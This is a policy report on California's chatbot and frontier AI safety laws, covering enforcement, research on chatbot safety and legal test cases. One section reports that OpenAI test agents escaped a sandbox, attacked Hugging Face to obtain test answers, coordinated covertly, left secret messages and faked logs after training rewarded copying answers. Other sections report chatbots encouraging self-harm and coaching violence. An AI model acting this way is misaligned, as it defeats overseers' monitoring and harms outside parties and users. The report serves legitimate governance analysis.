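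The Assembly passed SB 1119 by 64 votes to 4 and the Senate by 39 to 0. In *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, Adam Raine's parents, who were still suing OpenAI, called the bill "a serious and much needed step forward". Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10.

### Which operators must comply

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably covers ChatGPT as well as apps marketed as artificial friends. It sets no minimum number of users and, except for audits, no minimum revenue. The operator of a small companion app that runs on another company's model therefore has most of the same duties as OpenAI, whereas SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on a few large developers.

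SB 243's rules for minors applied only if an operator knew that a user was a minor. Under SB 1119, an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that apps will mostly rely on the age signals that phones and app stores must send under AB 1043. For people who use a chatbot through a web browser, the attorney general's rules for social media will set the standard. The draft rules would accept facial age estimates and identity documents, but not a user's own statement of age.

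Under the act, an operator that keeps children out only has to check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Character.AI, which announced a ban on users under 18 in October 2025, could therefore avoid nearly all of the act's other requirements. SB 1119 still gives companies a reason to exclude minors, as Newsom feared AB 1064 would, but that reason is weaker because a company can keep its young users if it takes reasonable precautions.

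The act deletes SB 243's rules for known minors on January 1, 2027, but their replacements do not start until July 1. For those six months, California's chatbot laws will apparently not require operators to remind minors to take breaks or to keep sexually explicit material from them. SB 243's self-harm protocol, which protects users of all ages, remains in effect.

### Assessing and reducing the risks

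Before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must assess the risks to children. The assessment covers four harms:

- physical or financial harm that the company could reasonably foresee;
- severe psychological or emotional harm, also foreseeable, to a reasonable child;
- a highly offensive and unlawful intrusion on privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

The operator must summarise its test results for each harm and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running its own tests. This requirement is useful because public benchmarks may miss harm that builds up over weeks.

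A modification counts if it materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs, so a new personality could require a new assessment even if the underlying model stayed the same. Utah's HB 286 would not require one in that case.

The operator must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" every risk it has identified. SB 53 has no such requirement, so a developer can comply with it by following a poor plan. A prosecutor enforcing SB 1119 could argue that an operator's measures were unreasonable. But the duty covers only the risks in the operator's own assessment, so a company that tests carelessly may have fewer risks to mitigate.

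Operators that allow children must also publish a child safety policy. It describes in general terms how the chatbot prevents harm and how the company complies with the act's rules on age checks, default settings, crises and advertising. Operators do not have to publish the risk assessment, whereas SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their assessments and the results.

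However, a vague policy under SB 1119 does less harm than a vague plan under SB 53, because SB 1119 sets most of the rules itself and the policy only explains how the company meets them.

### What happens in a crisis

An operator's crisis protocol must reduce the risk that its chatbot promotes suicide or self-harm to a child, and must refer the child to a crisis service. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

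- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could put the child in serious danger, and tell the child that it is doing so;
- give the child a quick way to connect directly to the 988 hotline or a similar service.

Under the final text of SB 1119, an operator can choose the hotline without telling a parent. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, instead reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. That description is close to the June version, which required operators to notify linked parents within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any covered harm.

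If the 15-year-old girl from the start of this report writes that she has pills beside her, and her parents have never linked an account, the operator will show her a button that calls 988. If they have linked one, the operator may still show her the same button without notifying them. This choice is defensible because some teenagers will stop confiding in a chatbot that may tell their parents, and some have dangerous parents. But the act already excuses the operator from notifying a parent when that would endanger the child, so it could have required the notice in all other cases.

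The operator must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. It must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, both in these cases and after it has warned a parent of an imminent threat. These records could help a bereaved family that sues.

### Time, memory and flattery

By default, a child can use a chatbot for up to one hour at a time and a total of two hours a day across an operator's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these limits. Parents can also block a child under 16 completely. The act does not limit total time across companies, so a child who reaches the limit on one company's app can open another company's.

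TechNet reasonably objected that such limits might suit an artificial friend but not a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. If ChatGPT is a companion chatbot, two hours of chemistry revision use up the day's allowance, and a student whose parents never link an account cannot extend it. The legislature could have let operators set different limits for different products based on their risk assessments, but it chose fixed numbers, which are easier for parents to understand and prosecutors to check.

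The default settings also turn off "persistent conversational memory", which lets a chatbot use earlier conversations in later ones. The June version would also have required a child's chats to be deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory. That would have protected privacy but destroyed evidence that a family might need.

The final law seems to allow memory by default for users aged 16 and 17 if the operator has effective safeguards to stop it from weakening the chatbot's other protections, such as a control that keeps the chatbot from returning to topics the operator considers risky. At any age, a chatbot may remember information needed to keep the child safe. This exception covers the use OpenAI described in its letter, which argued that memory helps ChatGPT recognise "concerning patterns". OpenAI preferred to have memory available throughout the teenage years, but the law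 requires a parent to turn on the ordinary feature for users aged 13 to 15.

The act also lists 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent with children. Besides encouraging self-harm, they include:

- expressing romantic interest in the child;
- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion;
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship;
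- discouraging the child from taking breaks, or from raising health or safety concerns with a suitable adult;
- encouraging the child to hide their use of the chatbot;
- "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

The last rule replaced a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies. The June version defined these as replies that validated a user's wishes, with the purpose or main effect of increasing engagement, to an extent likely to impair the user's autonomy. CalChamber's coalition called the definition subjective, and the American Innovators Network thought it might violate the First Amendment.

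California's new wording covers disproportionate praise, which a reviewer can recognise by reading a conversation, without having to prove what the company wanted. Washington's law refers to praise "designed" to foster attachment. But California's wording does not cover sycophancy that involves no praise. If a boy says that everyone at school hates him and the chatbot agrees, it has not praised him, but it may have made him feel much worse.

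SB 1119 differs from AB 1064's ban on dangerous capabilities mainly in requiring "reasonable measures". Under SB 1119, one harmful reply does not by itself prove a violation if the company took sensible precautions. A court will have to decide how much testing and filtering is enough.

### Incident reports and audits

SB 1119 requires less incident reporting than SB 53. Operators must let outsiders report dangers to them, and the attorney general must open a channel for consumer complaints by January 2028, but operators do not have to report incidents to the state. An operator that discovers its chatbot has been encouraging hundreds of children to starve themselves must reduce that risk before its next major release, but the act does not require it to tell the attorney general. The combined bills in other states would have required it to do so within 15 days. SB 243 still requires a yearly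 count of crisis referrals.

SB 1119 requires audits, which California's frontier law does not. A large operator needs its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first offers a companion chatbot to the public, if that is later. It then needs one every two years, and another before any major change that its own assessment finds would increase the risk to children. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had suggested the two-year cycle. Operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which helps start-ups but also leaves out many specialist companion apps.

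The auditor must report whether the operator has adopted and followed practices that comply with the act, and must describe tests of whether the operator's safeguards work. This audit is more demanding than the one in Illinois's SB 315, which a developer can pass by following its own plan, even a weak one. The operator must send a summary to the attorney general within 30 business days of receiving the report and post a shorter one online within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", and the operator may redact trade secrets and private information.

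A separate law, AB 1405, sets the rules on who may act as an auditor. Auditors may not have a financial interest that would impair their independence, evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 1, 2029, they must also register with the state. The first audits under SB 1119 are due by the same date, so a company that finishes early might hire an auditor who is not yet registered and so not yet bound by these rules.

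### Who can enforce the act

The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. They do not have to show that the child suffered harm. If an operator negligently failed to apply the time limits to 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million.

Children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting on their behalf, can also sue for damages, legal fees and a court order. They can sue over the crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings, notices and forbidden behaviour, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". A girl whose chatbot encouraged her to rely on it, and who gradually stopped seeing her friends, might find such distress hard to prove.

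Families will lose SB 243's minimum of $1,000 per violation for the rules on minors once those rules move into the new act.

### Comparison with SB 53

| | SB 53 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Operators of any size that allow children |
| Risk assessment | Company follows its own plan and publishes a summary | Compulsory before each major release, but not public |
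| Published document | Company's approach to ten matters | How the company prevents harm and complies with the act |
| Reducing risk | Company follows its own plan | Reasonable measures against each risk it identifies |
| Limits on the product | None | Time, memory, notifications and 14 kinds of behaviour |
| Reports of incidents to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | None |
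| Outside audits | None | Every two years for large operators, from 2029 |
| False statements about risk | Specifically banned | No specific ban |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $15,000 per child per violation |
| Lawsuits by injured people | No | Yes, for some violations |

SB 1119 goes further on most rows because legislators could be more specific. They knew from lawsuits what a dangerous conversation with a child looks like, but nobody in 2025 could be as specific about how a frontier model might help someone build a weapon. This difference does not explain why legislators left incident reports and whistleblower protection out of SB 1119, since both are useful for either kind of risk.

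### Employees who know about a danger

An engineer at a companion-app company with $40 million in revenue might find in tests that the chatbot encourages disordered eating, and her manager might delete the results from the risk assessment. SB 53's special protection would not apply, because her employer does not train a frontier model and the danger is not a catastrophic risk. SB 1119 would not give her an anonymous channel or a right to hear what the company did about her report.

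She could rely on California's general whistleblower law if she reasonably believed the deletion was illegal, and SB 1119 strengthens her position by requiring an honest assessment. She would have more difficulty if the chatbot were dangerous but broke no rule. The combined bills in Utah and Nebraska would have protected her in both situations if the danger was specific and substantial.

California's legislators were familiar with the idea. AB 1064 had included whistleblower protections until September 2025, and the committee's analysis of SB 1119 reproduced a letter in which 42 attorneys general asked AI companies to protect employees who raised concerns about sycophantic and delusional replies. AB 1405 protects employees of audit firms who report that their employer has broken the auditing rules, but the engineer's company doesn't need an auditor until 2032. Until then, she may be the only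 person who could tell the state what her manager deleted.

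## What the first year showed: compliance, enforcement and evidence that the measures work (2026)

Most of the laws described so far take effect in 2027 or later, so nobody can yet judge them by their results. SB 53 is the only frontier law already in force. It had been in effect for less than seven months when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company. The state office that collects incident reports concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to file one. New York's and California's chatbot laws have been in force for about as long as SB 53, but the most useful evidence on their measures comes from researchers who have tested how chatbots behave.

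### What developers published under SB 53

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks by July 2026. That does not prove that SB 53 applied to all five, because European deadlines were also approaching. The index credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits. But it said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions.

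A framework can have all three weaknesses and still comply with SB 53, which requires a company to describe its approach to thresholds, outside assessment and internal controls but does not prescribe any.

Some companies now separate the framework they publish to comply with the law from their voluntary safety policy. The news site TensorFeed reports that Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, and that OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. A company can then put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary document, which the state cannot enforce. The law still prohibits it from misleading the public in either document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

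A published plan shows what a company has promised, but outsiders have little means of checking whether the company keeps that promise. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. It concluded that the law provides "disclosure of intent", whereas safety requires verified compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

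The first public accusation came from a watchdog group, which alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The dispute concerned a statement in the model's safety report that OpenAI said was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

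Whoever was right, the case shows a problem with judging a company by its own plan. A company that makes an unclear promise can offer a reading under which it kept that promise, and SB 53 has no rule for whose reading prevails. New York's requirement to describe safety measures "in detail" may reduce this problem from January 2027.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In June and July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without internet access (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

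The models worked as agents, making their own decisions in pursuit of a goal. They found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test.

About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later established that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

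Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its training may have encouraged the behaviour. During one training run before the breach, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings for weaknesses when their proper tools were missing or broken. One exploited a flaw to get at the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for finishing the task.

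### Whether SB 53 required a report

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and does so in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena applied this definition in July, they were unsure whether the first condition was met because nobody had yet reported whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR published findings about secret messages and faked logs, which make it much easier to show that the condition was met.

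The second condition is probably satisfied too. OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking inside the sandbox, and there is no sign that it designed the test to make the agents deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

The third condition is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena point out that the financial damage was limited, and the incident fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But a large group of agents had carried out a cyberattack without human direction, which is one of the kinds of conduct listed in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The attack also showed that a sandbox and the developer's monitoring could fail at the same time. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that this was evidence of increased risk, but the act sets no baseline for measuring the increase.

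State officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported. He spoke before METR published its findings, but the office apparently kept this position afterwards, since a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The office's view does not bind a court. But the public record does not show that OpenAI had a duty to report, and a company's lawyers could reasonably have advised that it did not.

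Arnold and Llerena object that a company has to report deception only once the incident has demonstrated that a risk has grown, even though the state wants incident reports so that it can work out whether this has happened. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. An initial report would also give the two states few details, since it need not explain how difficult the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice or whether similar things had happened before.

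Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, because SB 1047's reporting rule covered events that raised the risk of critical harm even if they injured nobody. It is harder to know whether the bill's audits and safety duties would have prevented the attack.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

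### Other incidents and the missing count

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in 2026 that their AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local concludes that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. This is the site's judgment, not an official ruling, but the public accounts, though limited, support it. They mention no injuries, so only the law's clause on deception could apply, and they do not establish that the agents deceived their developers in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

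So the record does not show that Anthropic had to report its incidents under SB 53. An agent that broke into a hospital's computers without trying to mislead its developer would fall outside the clause. The developer would not have to report the break-in to the state unless someone died or was injured, or the damage exceeded $1 billion.

Nobody outside the government knows how many reports the state has received, because the reports are confidential and the state's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few incidents met the definition or that companies were ignoring the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, told its members it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

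Large frontier developers must also send the office confidential summaries of risks from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A summary about OpenAI's unreleased model might have alerted officials to what it could do, but the summaries cover only risks that a company has assessed.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The suit invokes California's Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). In it, Bonta also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about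 it. He wants the court to impose civil penalties and make the company change its practices.

Both of these legal grounds are much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets a prosecutor treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice, so Bonta could still rely on a breach of SB 53. But he does not have to show that the attack was a critical safety incident to argue that OpenAI acted unfairly or deceived people. As far as is publicly known, nobody has paid a penalty under SB 53 itself.

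Much of the dispute is over whether OpenAI withheld information. In the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Bonta had served a subpoena in late September. The state alleges that OpenAI responded with some public material, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has tested these allegations.

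OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate, but restricted them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards or response had been adequate. An auditor under Illinois's law will get fuller access, but only to judge whether the company has complied with the law and its own plan.

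*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still describes SB 53 as a critical first step, because it produces evidence for later laws. It recommends that California develop its capacity to evaluate models and make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. Several contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the state's emergency office. Few people understand these systems, and the state has to compete for them with the companies it regulates.

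OpenAI announced in August, before California sued, that it was using better isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its models. Publicity may therefore have done more than SB 53 to change its practices in this case.

### Enforcement against chatbot companies

The best-known chatbot lawsuits do not test the new chatbot laws. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine died before New York's and California's laws took effect, and their families relied on older kinds of claim. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, but it is not one of the twelve states with a companion-chatbot law. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of disregarding experts' warnings, collecting data from minors without meaningful parental oversight and falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. A court could accept all of these claims without deciding whether a crisis protocol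 or a three-hour reminder works.

It is unclear how much New York's attorney general or Californian families have used the new statutes. One obstacle to enforcement is that most breaches are hard to detect from outside the company. Anyone can open an app and check for a notice, but only the company knows how often its software fails to detect that a user is in distress.

Researchers have audited companion apps, though not for compliance with state law. For a study of dark patterns, Rauh and colleagues had two people annotate each app independently for most of the test. They recorded 87 cases in which an app hid, delayed or misrepresented information, and the annotators disagreed about only four. The researchers also reopened each app after 4 hours and after 25 hours to see what notifications it had sent.

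However, they found the apps through the Irish and British versions of Google's app store and sent each character only a few messages, so the test would not have revealed a missing three-hour reminder. To check compliance in California, a tester would need an account there, a session of more than three hours and a way to let the operator know that the user was a child. The same kind of scripted walk-through could do this fairly cheaply.

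### What companion apps say to people at risk

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested what Replika says to vulnerable users. They had a language model play nine characters, including people with depression, post-traumatic stress or eating disorders, and a man from the misogynistic "incel" subculture. A clinical psychologist helped choose the character descriptions. Each character first got to know a Replika boyfriend or girlfriend, then raised risky subjects in conversations of up to 15 turns.

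Another language model classed 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful across 1,674 exchanges in 25 scenarios. The rate was 62.5% when characters with eating disorders talked about compensating for food they had eaten, 56.2% when those with post-traumatic stress talked about using drugs or alcohol, and 31.2% when the incel character described violent ideas. Replika often mirrored what the character said or treated it as normal. Its replies mostly expressed curiosity or care and almost never expressed disapproval.

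The study shows what Replika said when two researchers deliberately steered the conversations towards danger, so the 15.2% is not an estimate of how often the app harms its users. Because a simulated person cannot get hurt, we also need other evidence to find out what such replies do to a real person.

Even so, it suggests a gap in the first chatbot laws. The two highest rates came from conversations about eating disorders and substance use, but the crisis protocols in New York and California deal with suicide and self-harm. Replika could have followed both protocols and still given many of those replies. Georgia's protocol comes closer to covering these conversations because it must address self-harm related to eating disorders.

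### Distress that emerges slowly

A crisis protocol works only if the system detects the crisis, and companies have reported good progress at this on their own tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 followed the company's rules for responding to delusion, psychosis and mania 93% of the time, up from 27%. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for an earlier model.

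These figures come from *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* by Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who suspected that such tests were too easy because they stated the user's distress clearly. They worked with three mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for help with everyday matters, such as what to cook or how to reply to a friend, and in passing reveals five signs of trouble, none of which amounts to a crisis by itself. One sign of depression, for example, is an apology for being slow after sleeping badly.

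The researchers gave each model the five signs either all in the 21st message or one at a time over the 21 messages. The support workers had decided in advance how strongly a model should respond, and they expected almost the same response either way. The table shows how often each model met their standard in more than 7,400 conversations.

| Model | All five signs in one message | Signs spread over the conversation |
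|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The standard was demanding. GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71% of conversations where the signs were spread out, but usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. A Claude model graded the replies, which might have favoured the two Claude models, but one of the researchers checked 80 of its grades and agreed closely with them.

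Because every model received the same words, the experiment is good evidence that spreading out the signs weakens the response. It is weaker evidence about the products people use, because the researchers tested the models directly, without the instructions, filters and memory that a company adds to an app such as ChatGPT. Real conversations can also run to thousands of messages.

Peart and colleagues observe that the laws of California and New York apply only once a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so they leave this kind of distress unaddressed. A law could require operators to test for it. California's SB 1119 may do so indirectly from July 2027, if a court agrees that an operator could reasonably foresee the harm. But a rule requiring chatbots to respond to several small signs would be hard to write and would produce many false alarms. Mental health professionals struggle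 with the same judgment. Of 1,538 people in one study who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had rated 88% as at low or no immediate risk at their last contact.

### Flattery and attachment

The rules against flattery have better experimental support than most chatbot measures, but almost all of it comes from studies of adults. Peart and colleagues summarise a comparison in which 11 widely used models approved of users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. This shows that models flatter people, but it doesn't show that flattery harms them.

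In a second experiment, 1,364 American adults used an AI assistant for three weeks, and some got a deliberately sycophantic one. By the end, that group was nearly as inclined to ask the assistant for personal advice as to ask close friends or family. Because the researchers decided who got which assistant, they can attribute the change to its behaviour. The experiment doesn't settle whether people then withdraw from their friends, and three weeks is a short time to find out.

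Both studies concern agreement and approval in general, so SB 1119's rule on excessive praise does not cover some of the behaviour for which the evidence is strongest.

Another trial followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used an assistant more each day were lonelier and socialised less. Such evidence might justify California's daily time limit. But participants largely chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the other way round. To test a limit properly, researchers would have to impose it on some users chosen at random.

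Anthis and colleagues' findings seem to point the other way. They asked 628 Americans, and then 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, to rate simulated conversations. Companion-like behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming a relationship, made people like and trust the chatbot less. But the participants were reading conversations they had not taken part in. A parent who reads a chatbot's declarations of affection in a transcript may find them off-putting even if the child who received them does not.

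### Reminders and referrals

A notice that a chatbot is not human helps someone who is confused about what they are talking to, but whether it weakens an attachment is much less clear. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post by a Replika user who wrote "I know this is an AI" and then worried about how his companion would cope if he could no longer talk to her. One post proves little about users in general, but it shows that a person can know a chatbot is an AI and still be attached to it.

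Reminding a teenager every hour that a chatbot is not human might also lead her to confide in it more, which legislators did not intend. In an experiment described by Peart and colleagues, people who believed a virtual interviewer was fully automated were less afraid of revealing things about themselves and showed sadness more intensely than those who thought a human was involved. If the teenager confides more, the operator could find it easier to notice that she is in danger, or she could come to confide only in the chatbot. The experiment used a single interview, so it doesn't show which is likelier over several months.

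OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week that contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. At that scale, even a small difference in how well referrals to a crisis line work would matter a great deal.

Users report both help and harm. In a British survey of 2,000 adults, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of those, 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. People may misjudge what helped them, and the survey could not include anyone who had died. But the answers are a reason to be cautious about rules that would make a chatbot end the conversation whenever a user mentions suicide.

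None of these studies followed users after a chatbot had given them a hotline number, so they cannot show how many called or whether the call helped. An operator could find out more by randomly varying the wording of its referrals and recording how many people press the button to call. The chatbot laws require operators to count their referrals, but not to compare different wordings.

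## Test cases: what the two kinds of law reach, miss and make difficult (December 2026)

The laws have produced few results so far, so this section compares them by applying their text to six cases, which range from a child hurt by a chatbot to a stolen model. Unless otherwise stated, each case takes place in California in August 2027, when SB 1119's rules for children will be in force alongside SB 53 and what remains of SB 243.

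### A child harmed by a general-purpose assistant

A 15-year-old girl uses a large frontier developer's general assistant for homework, then starts to confide in it. She writes that she is cutting herself. Over several weeks the assistant encourages her to continue, and she ends up in hospital.

SB 1119 was written for cases like this. It requires the company to have a crisis protocol and take reasonable measures to stop the assistant from encouraging a child to self-harm. If the company did not do so, her parents can sue on her behalf, and the attorney general or a local prosecutor can seek penalties. SB 243's self-harm protocol still applies, and a family that proves a breach of it can claim at least $1,000 per violation.

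Parents whose children have not been harmed have less power. The enacted text on GovBuddy bars private plaintiffs from basing a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law on a breach of SB 1119. A father who notices that the time limits are missing can complain to the company or the attorney general but cannot sue over it.

SB 53 adds very little. Its safety plans and its ban on false statements concern catastrophic risk, so a false claim that the assistant is safe for teenagers would not breach the ban. Its reporting duty is less clear, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" among reportable incidents without defining loss of control or setting a minimum number of victims. The girl's lawyer could argue that a model that encourages self-harm against its developer's rules is out of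 control. The more natural reading is that the model malfunctioned but remained under the company's control, because the company could have switched it off at any time. California's emergency office read the law narrowly after the Hugging Face attack and would probably do so here.

The state may therefore never hear about the girl unless her family complains. Her protection also depends on the company knowing her age. If she used her mother's tablet, the age signal may have identified her as an adult, and the company could argue that it had checked her age as SB 1119 prescribes. SB 243's protocol would still protect her because it covers users of all ages.

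### The same harm from a small companion app

Now suppose the girl used a companion app with $30 million in annual revenue. The app runs on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and modify.

The app's operator owes her nearly the same duties as the large developer did, because those duties under SB 243 and SB 1119 apply to operators of any size. The main difference is that SB 1119 exempts the operator from audits until 2032. The operator also need not disclose its risk assessment, so for several years no outsider will routinely check it.

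Penalties would hurt this company far more than a large one. At $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, a failure that affected 6,000 children could cost it a full year's revenue. But a small company may go bankrupt before a family collects any damages, and the obvious defendant would then be whoever trained the model.

The chatbot laws offer little help against that developer. California's laws apply to the company that makes the chatbot available to users. The version of Connecticut's bill that legislative staff analysed in April 2026 explicitly excluded anyone who supplies a model to somebody else, to the extent that the supplier does not solely decide how the model will interact with users. The family would have to rely on negligence or product liability claims.

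SB 53 would apply to the model's developer only if the model exceeded the compute threshold. Offering the weights for download would then count as deploying the model, so the developer would have to publish a transparency report that includes the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A licence might forbid companion apps for children, for example, but SB 53 does not require the developer to enforce that restriction.

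Fine-tuning a frontier model does not seem to make the app company a frontier developer. SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards a model's total computation, but whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the company itself used or intends to use.

A teenager who downloads the model and runs it on her own computer is harder to protect, because there may be no operator to maintain a crisis protocol or notice that she needs help.

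### Delusion and violence: the Gavalas suit

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on October 2, 2025. His father, Joel Gavalas, says Jonathan had fallen in love with Google's Gemini chatbot. He sued Google for wrongful death and product liability on March 4, 2026.

Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports the suit's claim that the man first used Gemini for ordinary purposes, such as help with his writing. After two months, his use ended in what the complaint calls a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide". O'Brien (2026) reports that, according to the suit, Gemini sent him to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's international airport that would leave no witnesses or records. International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*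 adds that he had failed to find an android body for Gemini to inhabit.

The complaint also blames Google's design choices, alleging that the company tried to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency" and lacked proper safeguards even though Gavalas had shown signs of suicidal thinking (Jones, 2026, *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide*). According to NPR, Google responded that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline. The claims against Google are a family's allegations, and no attack took place.

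No companion-chatbot law covered Gavalas. Florida has none, and he died a month before New York's, the earliest, took effect. If the same thing happened to a Californian in August 2027, SB 243 would require a protocol for preventing content about suicide and for referring him to a crisis service. The referral that Google describes would satisfy part of that duty. If Gemini then coached him to kill himself, that would be evidence that the rest of the protocol had failed, though the law sets no standard for how reliable a protocol must be.

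SB 243 does not require the protocol to cover violence against other people, though a few states do. Connecticut's bill, as analysed in April, required operators to detect messages that clearly showed a risk of imminent physical violence, prevent the chatbot from encouraging it, and refer the user to mental health services. The analysis mentions no duty to warn the police or a possible victim. Operators might also detect the danger late, because they are required to check what the user writes, whereas the Gavalas complaint alleges that the chatbot proposed the violence.

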